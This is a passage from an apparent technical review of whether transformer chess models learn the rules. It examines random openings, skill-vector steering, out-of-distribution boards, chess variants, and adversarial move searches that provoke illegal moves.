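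The win rate fell far below 50 percent, so random openings that give one side a winning advantage do not explain the drop. If luck in the opening decided most games, each side would win about half of them.

The network may have learned only superficial patterns of play. In another blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), Karvonen offers a different explanation. Training taught the network to predict how a game continues, not to win it. Strong players do not open with 20 random moves, so weak moves are the best prediction after such an opening. The network plays the moves it predicts, so it plays weakly.

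Karvonen tested this explanation by training a probe to distinguish players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing its input. In ordinary games, the probe was 90.5 percent accurate using the larger network's activations, compared with about 70 percent using those of an untrained network. It classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

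This alone is fairly weak evidence, because the probe could only output "low" or "high" and was not trained on games with random openings. A stronger test is to alter the activations that reflect skill and see whether the network plays better.

Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, did the same for 2,000 games between weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a "skill vector", a list of 512 numbers for each layer. Adding a multiple of it to the activations pushes the network towards predicting strong play, and subtracting it does the opposite. The table gives the network's win rates against Stockfish level 0, in percent.

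| Network and start of game | Unaltered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate after random openings from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. The vector is the same in every position, so it cannot contain information about which move is good in a particular position. The network must already have been able to find the better moves.

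A comparison of the two networks supports the same conclusion. The larger network scores 20 percentage points more than the smaller one from the normal start, but only one point more after random openings. Adding the skill vector widens that lead to 12 points. The larger network still had extra ability in the unfamiliar games, but hardly used it without the vector.

A fall in strength is therefore weak evidence that a model trained to imitate players lacks knowledge. The model may be unable to find good moves, or it may predict that the players in such a game would not find them. In *Chessformer*, a student project that repeated much of Karvonen's work, Malmborg and Östlund (2025) raise a related problem. They expect a model trained to predict moves to play worse against a weaker opponent, so a single Elo rating may misrepresent its ability.

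### How much imitation can explain

The larger network's win rate fell by 52.9 percentage points after random openings, and adding the skill vector restored only about half of that loss (26.5 points). The vector also helps a little from the normal start, so a fairer comparison uses it in both settings. The win rate after random openings is then still 29 points lower.

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen leaves open whether the rest of the loss comes from poor generalisation or from a poor intervention. The method is crude, and adding too large a multiple of the vector makes the network output random characters, so a better method might recover more. But Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best result, so 43.2 percent may slightly overstate what this method achieves.

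A network that generalises poorly may still have learned the rules. Stöckl cites a 1973 study by Chase and Simon, who found that good chess players easily remember typical positions but have trouble with random ones. Part of human skill thus depends on familiar arrangements, and players who know the rules perfectly may also play worse in unfamiliar positions. Stockfish relies less on familiarity because it can search from any position.

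Imitation explains illegal moves much less well than it explains weak moves. Lichess does not let players make illegal moves, so games between weak players contain no more of them than games between strong players. Karvonen's explanation implies that a good predictor should respond to a random opening with "legal, low skill moves".

Weak play could have a small indirect effect because it is harder to predict. The network may spread its probability over more legal moves, and an illegal move can then rank first with less probability. But a network with an accurate model of the rules would give illegal moves almost no probability in any game.

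The legal-move rate after random openings is a better test of rule learning than the win rate. Karvonen reports that more than 98 percent of the networks' moves were still legal with the skill vector, but gives no separate figure for games with random openings.

### Legal moves in random games

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, measured how often their model's most probable move was legal in games that consisted entirely of random legal moves. The model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million Lichess games, given as lists of moves in UCI notation.

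| Test positions | Legal moves (percent) |
|---|---|
| Human games | 100.0 |
| Human games, king in check | 100.0 |
| Random games | 99.9 |
| Random games, king in check | 96.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Allie has learned the rules and generalises reasonably well to out-of-distribution positions. The overall figure of 99.9 percent is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because local patterns that ignored king safety would also be right in most positions without a check. Checks are more informative, and Allie's error rate in random games was 3.4 percent when the king was in check, compared with about 0.1 percent overall. If only 3 percent of the positions were checks, they would account for nearly all the errors.

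Allie has clearly learned a good deal about checks. In the example from the previous section, a model using patterns that ignored checks would be right only about a tenth of the time, far below Allie's 96.6 percent. But a model that had learned the rules would be as reliable in random games as in human games, where Allie made almost no errors.

Allie could also be making these errors because it loses track of the board, which it has to reconstruct from the moves. The high legal-move rate outside check does not rule this out. A model that has misplaced one distant bishop can still make a legal move in most positions, but if that bishop is giving check, most of the moves that look legal to the model will be illegal. The random games may also contain unusual kinds of check. The result is good evidence of a weakness in unfamiliar games, but it does not identify the cause.

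Allie could help show how much of Chess-GPT's loss of strength comes from imitation. Zhang and colleagues give Allie both players' Elo ratings at the start of each game, so it does not have to infer skill from the moves alone. A tester could set both ratings high, begin with a random opening and measure how well Allie plays. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

Malmborg and Östlund trained networks of the same sizes as Chess-GPT, but treated each move as a single symbol instead of spelling it out in characters. On 10,000 random positions absent from the training data, the smaller network's first choice was legal 98.7 percent of the time and the larger network's 99.2 percent. Their supervisor, Gouverneur (2026), calls these positions out-of-distribution in the project note *Chess-GPT*.

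That description may be too strong, because Malmborg and Östlund do not say they generated the positions with random moves, and positions drawn at random from new human games would also be absent from the training data. Their rates are lower than Karvonen's, but their networks also have lower win rates against Stockfish level 0, at 25 and 36 percent. Weaker training could explain both differences. They write that they used 16 million games, but their summary of the data lists only 1.6 million.

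Malmborg and Östlund's larger network passed a 90 percent legal-move rate after 2,000 training steps, but took 572,000 steps to pass 99 percent. One would expect this rapid early progress and long tail of errors if simple patterns cover most positions and the remaining cases are much harder to learn. Malmborg and Östlund suggest that, in most positions, a model may not need a sophisticated representation of the board to play legal moves at an acceptable rate. They also conclude that their model failed to generalise the rules as well as a human player would.

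Further evidence suggests that random openings make chess models follow the rules less reliably. Balogh and Jelasity's attacks, described in a later section, provoked illegal moves more often after longer random openings.

### Games without a check

Random games change many things at once, including the arrangement of the pieces, the kinds of check and the apparent skill of the players. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, isolated one part of the rules by training chess models only on games without checks, then testing them at the first check of other games. This is similar to removing an opening in Othello, except that the withheld games contain checks, which limit the legal moves.

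Games without a check still contain evidence about king safety, because players never move a pinned piece off the line of attack or put their king on an attacked square. A network could learn from these games that no move may leave the king under attack, which would let it respond correctly to a check. However, the games are equally consistent with a weaker rule that forbids exposing the king to a new attack but allows a player to ignore an existing one. The test shows how far the networks generalized beyond what was needed to fit their training data.

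Networks trained on games without checks partly learned how to respond to check. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of boards on which the king was in check. They compared the same two moves on both boards, and each move was legal on only one of them. A network that ignored the rest of the board would never rank the legal move higher on both boards, and one that guessed independently on each would do so in a quarter of the pairs. The smallest network trained without checks, with 9.7 million parameters, succeeded in 65 percent of the pairs, and one with 163 million parameters succeeded in 78 percent. Networks trained on all kinds of game succeeded in 93 to 97 percent.

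The networks were almost as good as normally trained ones at choosing a legal reply. They ranked the player's actual move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for the normally trained networks. This measure ignores illegal moves, so a network can do well on it and still break the rules. Much of what makes a reply to check good, such as winning a piece, also makes a move good in other positions.

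In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left checks in the training games but excluded the replies to check from the training loss, so the network could read these replies but never had to predict them. When the king was in check, a network with 64 million parameters gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check. A normally trained network gave such moves 2 percent.

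Marosi and Antal also examined whether learning to answer one kind of check helps with another. A player cannot block a check from a knight, so the king must move or another piece must capture the knight. In other positions, blocking the line of attack is the only legal reply. Before it had been trained on any replies to check, the smallest network assigned 57 percent of its probability to legal moves in knight checks and 39 percent in positions that required a block.

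Training the network on 3,072 replies to knight checks raised the probability of a legal move to 90 percent in new knight checks, but lowered it from 39 to 35 percent in positions that required a block. Training on the same number of ordinary moves produced the same fall. Training on blocks instead raised the probability to 89 percent in the positions that required one.

Learning to handle knight checks did not help the network with blocks, which suggests that it learned separate local patterns for different kinds of check. If it had used one procedure to test whether any move left its king under attack, both should have improved. This network was very small, and the larger ones did better on the paired boards, so they may rely less on such patterns.

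## Boards the model cannot have seen: constructed positions and chess variants

Random openings produce unusual boards, but the training games may still have contained similar ones. If a model that takes a list of moves as input fails on these boards, it may have either lost track of the position or misapplied a rule. Researchers can avoid both problems by deleting every example of a chosen kind of board from the training data, then testing on such boards with a model that takes the board itself as input.

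### Deleting surplus pieces from ChessBench

Mészáros and colleagues used ChessBench, the dataset that Ruoss and colleagues made from Lichess games played in February 2023. For each board, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. The move with the highest estimate became the label.

Mészáros and colleagues started with 527.6 million labelled boards and removed the 2.2 million (0.43 percent) that had surplus pieces, such as a second queen or two bishops on same-coloured squares. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the remaining 525.4 million, going through them almost five times.

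Without this deletion, a legal move on a board with three white queens would be little evidence that the model had learned the rules, because it could have trained on many such boards. After the deletion, no side in the training data ever had a surplus piece, although the rules allow them. A network could have relied on this regularity, for example by working out queen moves with a method that only works with one queen per side, and training would never have penalised it.

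The filter does not catch every promoted piece. A player who loses the queen and later promotes a pawn to a queen has one queen again, so the board looks ordinary and stays in the data. Boards just before a promotion also stay, so the model could still learn to promote pawns.

Mészáros and colleagues call the ability they are testing rule extrapolation, a term that *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) introduced for formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey several rules at once. Suppose every training string contains as many a's as b's and puts all the a's first. A prompt that starts with "ba" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still complete it with equal numbers of a's and b's. If it does, it has learned to apply the first rule even where the second fails. The chess experiment uses boards that break the regularity about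 surplus pieces and tests whether the model still follows the rules about how pieces move.

### Results on eight sets of boards

Two of the test sets are in-distribution, one of Lichess puzzles and one of positions from ordinary games. Three more contain the kinds of board the filter removed.

Two sets consist of shuffled starting positions. Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, rearranges the pieces behind the pawns and gives Black the mirror image of White's arrangement. The king must start between the rooks, and the bishops must start on squares of opposite colours. These two restrictions allow 960 arrangements, including the usual one. The other set drops both restrictions.

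For the last set, Mészáros and colleagues gave White a king, two to four rooks and three to 15 knights, and Black only a king, with White to move. Some of these boards could never arise in a game, since a side can have at most ten knights, but the rules still determine which moves are legal.

| Test boards | Number | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
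| Puzzles, in-distribution | 1,000 | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Game positions, in-distribution | 1,000 | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles, OOD | 1,000 | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with surplus pieces | 1,000 | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 1,000 | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 959 | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Freely shuffled starting positions | 1,000 | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
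| Knights and rooks | 1,000 | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The results on all six OOD sets rule out a lookup table, as explained earlier. The model's errors show more about what it learned instead.

The model probably makes a few illegal moves even on in-distribution boards, despite its perfect scores on them. When it played whole games of ordinary chess against weakened versions of Stockfish, 99.92 percent of its moves were legal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promotions could explain the illegal moves, because 0.29 percent of the boards it faced in these games were OOD. But if the model erred on 2.8 percent of those boards, as it did on the surplus-piece set, they would account for only about a tenth of its illegal moves. The rest probably came from boards without surplus pieces, at a rate of about one in every 1,400. A sample of 2,000 boards could easily contain no such errors, and a deliberate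 search for failures, the subject of the next section, is better at finding them.

### Pinned pieces and boards with few legal moves

The model made only four illegal moves on the OOD puzzles, and all four moved a pinned piece. In one, Black's queen goes from d5 to g2, which would be checkmate if it were legal, but a white queen on b3 pins it to Black's king.

A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the 1,000 puzzles, so the model failed in 1.2 percent of them. This rate makes its handling of pins look slightly better than the evidence supports, because in many of these puzzles the best move probably has nothing to do with the pinned piece, and a model that ignored pins would also have played legally. A harder test would use only positions where the pinned piece has a move that would be very strong if it were legal, as in the example with the queen.

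The puzzle results are also weak evidence that surplus pieces cause errors. If the model had the same small error rate on both sets of puzzles, all four errors would fall in the OOD set by chance one time in 16.

Surplus pieces in ordinary game positions led to 28 illegal moves, seven times as many as in the puzzles. This is likely because many of these positions are lopsided and leave the player with few options. About 46 percent have fewer than ten legal moves, compared with 11 percent of the in-distribution game positions and 5 percent of the OOD puzzles. Players with few legal moves are often in check, or have little left except a king surrounded by attacked squares.

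A shortage of legal moves cannot fully explain the errors. The two in-distribution sets contain 216 boards with fewer than ten legal moves, and the model played legally on all of them. If all 28 errors came from the surplus-piece boards with fewer than ten legal moves, its error rate on those boards would be about 6 percent. At that rate, the model would be expected to make about 13 errors on the 216 in-distribution boards. If some of the 28 errors came from boards with more legal moves, a shortage would not explain those errors. Unfamiliarity probably contributed, although the lopsided boards may also involve harder checks.

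### Errors that have nothing to do with king safety

A shuffled starting position has no checks or pins because every piece stands behind its own side's pawns. The model still made 34 illegal moves on the 959 Chess960 boards.

The score of 96.5 percent is much less impressive than it looks. The pawns are in their usual places, so moving any of them one or two squares forward is legal however the other pieces are arranged. A model that always played d2d4 would score 100 percent without using any information about the back rank.

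Mészáros and colleagues report that the model advanced a pawn on 851 boards and moved a knight on 74. These account for all 925 legal moves. Apart from the 851 pawn advances, the model made 108 moves, and almost a third of them (34) were illegal. Mészáros and colleagues do not describe these errors, but the model may, for example, have tried to play a knight from g1 to f3 when a different piece stood on g1.

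The boards with knights and rooks are more informative because they have no pawns to provide a safe move. Black has only a king, which cannot give check or pin anything, so White can break the king-safety rule only by moving its king next to Black's.

The table of 1,968 local patterns described earlier would therefore make almost no mistakes on these boards, but the model made 98 illegal moves in 1,000. So the model cannot be a set of exact piece-movement patterns that lacks only the king-safety rule. Its errors must involve simpler matters, such as which piece is on a square, whether a square is occupied or whether a path is clear.

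This result is evidence against both a perfect model of the rules and the simplest version of the local-pattern hypothesis. An exact pattern for a knight move would involve two squares, so adding ten more knights elsewhere would not affect it. The rest of the board seems to interfere with whatever the network computes.

One possible cause is crowding. White has 13 pieces on an average board of this kind, if the numbers of knights and rooks are spread evenly over their ranges. Excluding the knight being moved, the other 12 occupy about 19 percent of the remaining squares. A model that knew how knights move but ignored its own pieces would land on one of them roughly a fifth of the time. The model's error rate is about half that, so it may have taken occupied squares into account only some of the time. Sorting the errors by the number of knights would help test this, as would checking how many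 of them land on a white piece.

Pleiss and colleagues found a different source of error on their boards with randomly placed pieces, where the side to move was in check 54 percent of the time. Checks accounted for 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves, depending on which commercial language model they tested. The boards with knights and rooks show that a model can also break rules on strange boards when no check is possible.

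### Whether the moves were good

On the OOD puzzles, the model's moves were almost as good as on the ordinary ones. It played Stockfish's top move on 67.7 percent of boards, down from 70.5 percent, and fully solved 54.7 percent of puzzles, down from 58.8 percent. But in game positions, extra pieces reduced its agreement with Stockfish from 56.3 to 30.5 percent.

Mészáros and colleagues point out that a Lichess puzzle has only one good move at each step, so any strong player will choose the same move as Stockfish. But a player with three queens may have a dozen winning moves, and can choose a different one from Stockfish and still win.

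ChessBench's labels make this problem worse. Ruoss and colleagues gave every move that leads to a forced mate a winning chance of 100 percent, however long the mate takes, and chose arbitrarily between moves with equal values. The model therefore had little opportunity to learn which winning move is fastest. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, note that models trained on such values can play aimlessly in won positions. Measuring the loss in winning chances would show how often the model's moves spoiled a position.

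On the shuffled starting positions, by contrast, the top-ten score makes the model look better than it is. Leaving aside castling, White has at most 20 legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues argue that only about 12 of them are likely, since players seldom begin by moving a pawn one square. If the top ten moves were all among those 12, a random choice from the 12 would be in the top ten 83 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the model. The model's top choice matched Stockfish's on 22.7 percent of Chess960 boards. Always playing d2d4 would have matched on 15.6 percent, since that was Stockfish's top choice on 150 of the 959 boards.

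The model also adapted its opening moves to the new arrangements less than Stockfish did. It played d2d4 or c2c4 on 72 percent of the boards, while Stockfish did so on 28 percent.

On the boards with knights and rooks, the model's choices were about as good as random legal moves by this measure. White has roughly 65 legal moves on a typical board, so a random one would be Stockfish's first choice about 1.5 percent of the time and in its top ten about 15 percent. The model's figures were 2.0 and 13.8 percent. These figures show that the model did not find the quickest wins, but it may still have kept a winning position, as most legal moves probably do. Although 90 percent of the model's moves were legal, they showed almost no sign of a preference for the best ones.

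### Full games of Chess960

A single move from a starting position shows little about how well a model plays Chess960, so Ruoss and colleagues had their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, play whole games on Lichess. Against other programs, it was rated 2,054 in ordinary blitz chess and 1,539 in Chess960. The network chose from a list of legal moves, so illegal moves cannot explain the drop of more than 500 points. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change from the training data was too large for the network.

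Mészáros and colleagues' model had a Lichess rating of 1,550 in ordinary bullet chess (very fast games) and 1,571 in Chess960. They conclude that it plays Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess against Lichess players.

These ratings are hard to compare. They come from separate pools of players, and the model ranked above 48.5 percent of players in the first and 42.9 percent in the second. It played humans in 14 percent of its ordinary games and 57 percent of its Chess960 games. It drew 41 percent of its ordinary games and 14 percent of its Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest threefold repetition, which the model cannot detect, as a reason for the draws. Such draws may have lowered its ordinary rating.

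A tournament against Stockfish at levels 0 to 4 provides a better comparison because the model faced the same opponents in ordinary chess and Chess960. It scored 61 percent in ordinary chess, finishing third of six players, and 36 percent in Chess960, finishing fifth. This is a drop of about 180 points by the Elo formula.

Mészáros and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between Lichess and the tournament. On their account, Chess960 weakens the model's human opponents as well as the model, because people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in standard chess and Chess960.

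Training on Chess960 can remove most of the loss in playing strength. Schultz and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on several board games, including Chess960, and compared it with a model from Ruoss and colleagues. The two were about equally strong in ordinary chess, rated 142 and 145 points above Stockfish level 10. In Chess960, the model that had trained on it was still 137 points above that level, while the other model's lead fell to 67. The models differ in other ways, but their similar strength in ordinary chess suggests that training on Chess960 accounts for much of the gap there.

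### Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmating Black, and Black wins by capturing everything White has. This test gives the model only the board, with no indication that Black's goal is different. A later section covers tests that also give the model the changed rule.

The model's legal-move rate in the tournament fell from 99.92 percent in ordinary chess to 99.36 percent in Chess960 and 95.96 percent in Horde. If errors were independent, it would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 97 percent of ordinary games, 77 percent of Chess960 games and 19 percent of Horde games.

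The rate was lower for White (94.74 percent) than for Black (97.18 percent), although White has no king and so cannot break the king-safety rule. This resembles the result on the boards with knights and rooks. In both cases, the side to move has many identical pieces, and the illegal moves break simple rules about how pieces move.

The model came last in the Horde tournament, scoring 15 percent against Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that can play chess variants. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of its 250 as Black, but 76 is the total for both colours. Their table of results implies 45 wins as Black, and only this figure fits the overall score, since there were no draws.

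They also argue that the model adapted to Black's new objective, because it captured pieces and did better as Black than as White. This evidence is weak. Capturing undefended pieces is a good idea in ordinary chess too, so the model could have learned it there. Black also had an advantage in this tournament, winning 61 percent of the games between different levels of Fairy-Stockfish, so a player that had learned nothing about the new goal might still win more often as Black.

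### The order in which the model learned

Mészáros and colleagues also tracked how the model's predictions changed during training. On one puzzle with Black to move, the untrained network spread its probability almost evenly over the squares a move could start from. It then learned to move only black pieces, and it stopped predicting moves for a pawn on f7 that had no legal moves. By the end of training, it gave most of the probability to one knight.

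The model's top choice became reliably legal on a set of 1,000 in-distribution puzzles before it did on a set of 1,000 OOD puzzles. The total probability it assigned to legal moves followed in the same order. Most of the improvement came in the first million of 10 million training steps, after which legality slowly approached 100 percent.

The model first learned to move its own pieces, which Mészáros and colleagues see as a sign of compositional understanding. But this rule is also one of the easiest regularities to learn, because it applies to every training board and checking it requires only the side to move and the piece on the starting square. A network that learned local patterns in order of how much they reduce the loss would probably also learn it first.

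The delay between improvement on one set of puzzles and improvement on the other is more informative. A network that learned a general procedure for legal moves in a single step should improve on both sets at the same time. The delay suggests that the model's early knowledge worked better on familiar boards and became more general with training.

These measurements do not test whether a network gives probability to every legal move, since a network that gave all its probability to one legal move would also score 100 percent.

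Schultz and colleagues came closer to such a test by training their model to list every legal move with its value. They tested it on randomly generated boards far from its training data. Of the moves it listed, 99.7 percent were legal, and it listed 99.7 percent of the legal moves. When asked for the best move, it gave a legal one 99.6 percent of the time.

These results are stronger evidence of rule learning than results from tests that require only one legal move per board, because the model could not rely on a few safe moves. They also show that a transformer can handle strange boards much better than one might expect from the 90.2 percent on knights and rooks. The comparison is loose, however, because this model has ten times as many parameters, faced different boards, and had complete lists of legal moves in its training data. A behavioural-cloning model trains on one move per board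 and has to infer the other legal moves.

### How many and what kinds of position

Training data can determine whether a model rarely or usually breaks the rules. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that predicts the best move from a FEN string. Tang tested all three on the same 600 positions from puzzles with a forced mate in one to three moves.

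| Training positions | Number | Training text (characters) | Legal moves (%) | Best moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games between versions of Stockfish | 54,681 | 25 billion | 28.3 | 2.2 |
| Lichess puzzles | 13,341,057 | 500 billion | 98.5 | 81.7 |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 500 billion | 99.5 | 84.6 |

The puzzles were out of distribution for the first version, which had trained only on positions from whole games, but not for the second, which had trained on puzzles. Tang had removed the test positions from the training puzzles by comparing complete FEN strings, so the same board with different move counters could have remained in the training set.

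Tang concludes that the distribution of training positions is a dominant factor in whether a model plays legal moves, but the experiment cannot establish this because the amount of data also changed. The puzzle set has 244 times as many positions, and the network was trained on 20 times as much text. The first version had only 54,681 positions, so it must have been trained on each of them several thousand times and could easily have memorised them.

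Two further tests would separate the explanations. If a network trained on 54,681 puzzle positions also broke the rules most of the time, the cause would be the small number of training positions. If the first version played legal moves in positions from new games between versions of Stockfish, the unfamiliar type of position would be the cause.

The third version adds little evidence either way. With the game positions added to the puzzles, illegal moves fell from nine to three in 600, which could be chance.

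Ruoss and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison, though it measured the quality of moves rather than their legality. They trained two networks on boards from the same million games for the same number of steps. For one network, they sampled every distinct board equally often. For the other, they sampled boards as often as they occurred in the games, so more of its training was on common openings. The first network solved 83.3 percent of puzzles and the second solved 49.9 percent, so a greater variety of training positions helped.

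KinGPT's first version also shows that a model may learn little from seeing all the parts of the game. If its training boards had about 20 pieces each, they contained more than a million placed pieces, an average of about 1,400 for each combination of piece, colour and square. On the puzzles, it made legal moves far more often than the 1.5 percent expected from random guessing, but it still broke the rules in most positions. The training moves were much sparser than the pieces, with an average of only about 28 per UCI code, and rare codes may not have occurred at all.

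### Familiar pieces in new combinations

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model shows compositional generalisation, the ability to combine learned parts in ways that did not occur in training. One objection is that the boards are less new than they appear. The model trained on 525 million boards, so it must have seen queens, knights and rooks on practically every square. The deletion removed only certain combinations of these pieces. A third queen moves like the first, so a pattern that checks a few squares would work for both.

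This reply limits what the claim implies but does not refute it, since compositional generalisation means combining familiar parts in new ways. Local patterns can also be compositional, and if they were exact, they would produce legal moves on most boards with surplus pieces, even without a general rule about king safety.

The results show that the network did not rely heavily on the usual absence of surplus pieces. If its method had required a single queen, it would probably have made far more than 28 errors in 1,000 positions. But it did not generalise completely. With many knights on the board, it broke rules that depend on two squares, even though it had seen both squares in every relevant state many times. A fully compositional model would have applied those rules as reliably as on ordinary boards.

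The study's main claim is more cautious in later versions. The October 2025 abstract contains the claim that "Transformers exhibit compositional generalization". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes "robust rule-based reasoning" and more limited strategic reasoning. It still suggests that the course of training points to an emergent compositional understanding of the game.

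A stricter experiment would withhold some combinations of piece and square from the training data. For example, researchers could delete every board with a white knight on c6, along with every move of a white knight to that square. The network would still see white knights on all other squares, and black knights and other white pieces on c6. If it then moved a white knight correctly to and from c6, it would have transferred a rule to a square where it had never seen that piece. A network that learned a separate pattern for each piece and square could not do this, because it would have had no examples from which to learn the patterns for a white knight on c6.

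## Searching for the move sequence that makes a model err

A legal-move rate is an average over the positions sampled, so a model with a badly wrong picture of the game can still score close to 100 percent if most of those positions are easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A player may choose any column that is not full, and the game continues until the grid is full.

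A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the discs, still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because it can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. If every column is equally likely to hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, the chance that none is full is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence. Their Connect-4 example shows that a model can come very close to this standard on average while being far from recovering the rules. A chess model that relies on local patterns and ignores king safety could do the same.

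### Histories that reach the same position

Vafa and colleagues propose tests that look further ahead than the next move. The tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states. It implies that for any two states that really differ, some continuation, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other.

The chess openings e2e4 e7e5 and e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8 leave the pieces on the same squares, but in the longer one both kings have moved, so neither side may castle. For the next four half-moves, the same moves are legal after both openings. On the fifth, White could castle after the shorter opening (g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5 e1g1) but not after the longer one. A model that ignored the king moves would therefore pass any test of the next move in this position.

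The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows some continuations after only one of them. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each step a probability above 1 percent. The random Connect-4 program treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test and fail every distinction test.

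Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100 percent of the turns these networks predicted were possible at the current intersection. But the network trained on shortest routes passed the compression test for 10 percent of states, and one trained on random walks passed it for 50 percent.

They also tested the Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games passed the compression test for 98 percent of boards, while the one trained on championship games passed it for almost none. The championship network's low score is not strong evidence that it failed to learn the rules. A network that imitates strong players gives low probabilities to bad moves, and the probability it gives a move can depend on how the players reached the board. The same legal move could get 2 percent after one sequence of moves and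 0.5 percent after another that leads to the same board, which would count as a compression failure even if the network had learned the rules.

Vafa and colleagues had two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random games, play out games in which some of their moves were replaced with random legal ones. Without replacements, the championship network completed every game legally. It completed 66 percent of games legally when 1 percent of moves were replaced, and only 5 percent when 10 percent were replaced. The network trained on random games still completed 97 percent legally with 10 percent of moves replaced. The championship network was apparently reliable only in the kinds of games it produced itself.

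### An opponent that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity object that the 1 percent threshold is arbitrary. Their alternative needs no threshold because it relies only on the move the model outputs. They have a program play only legal moves against the model and wait for the model to make an illegal one.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 move-list models, each with 86 million parameters, by combining six datasets with four training objectives. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They removed all games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, as the rest of this section does.

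One objective is ordinary next-move prediction. Another replaces the player's move with all the legal moves, so the model learns to spread its probability evenly over the squares from which a piece can move, and then over the squares that piece can reach. This trains the model directly on which moves are legal, including terrible ones that no player would choose. The other two objectives are the same as these, but with a board probe trained together with the model.

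In each test game, the model plays Black and always outputs its most probable move. The game starts with ten moves from one of the model's training games, and each opponent plays 1,000 such games against each model. The strongest of the five opponents chooses White's moves as follows:

1. It lists White's legal moves in the current position.
2. It adds each of them in turn to the game so far and runs the model to find the probability of every possible reply.
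3. For each white move, it notes the probability of the most likely illegal reply.
4. It plays the white move for which that probability is highest.
5. If the model's reply is legal, it starts again from the new position.

In the earlier notation, after a game s the program plays the legal move a that maximises max M(b | sa), where b ranges over the replies that are not in W(sa). Suppose White has three legal moves, and the most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2, 12 and 30 percent. The program plays the third of these moves. The model may still reply legally, for example if it gives 45 percent to a legal move. The program looks only one reply ahead, so it cannot plan a trap that takes several moves to set up.

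The other opponents are simpler. One plays random legal moves, another plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, and a third plays the one with the highest, so the model in effect plays both sides. The fourth chooses moves meant to mislead a board probe.

The table shows results for the six models trained on ordinary next-move prediction. The "search" column shows results against a variant of the strongest opponent that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the highest. In the last column, the model continued the game without an opponent.

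| Training games | Legal moves in unseen games (%) | Games with an error: random opponent (%) | Search (%) | No opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 61.6 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 56.3 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 67.3 | 99.4 | 26.3 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40 | 82.3 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77 | 14.9 | 64.4 | 31.6 |
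| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85 | 10.7 | 48.1 | 42.7 |

Larger datasets made the models more reliable. But a random opponent made the model trained on 10 million random games err more than six times as often as the one trained on Lichess games, even though their legal-move rates were practically the same.

Part of this gap probably comes from playing strength. After the opening, games against the random opponent lasted 50 moves on average for the Lichess model and 107 for the model trained on random games. A model that has learned to win can checkmate a random player quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to make an illegal move. Training on random games doesn't teach a model to play for checkmate.

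### From moves to games

If a model plays legally with probability r on each move and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is 1 − rⁿ. One player makes at most 75 moves in a game of 150. For the Lichess model, r is 0.9985, so about 11 percent of games that long would contain an illegal move (1 − 0.9985⁷⁵ ≈ 0.11).

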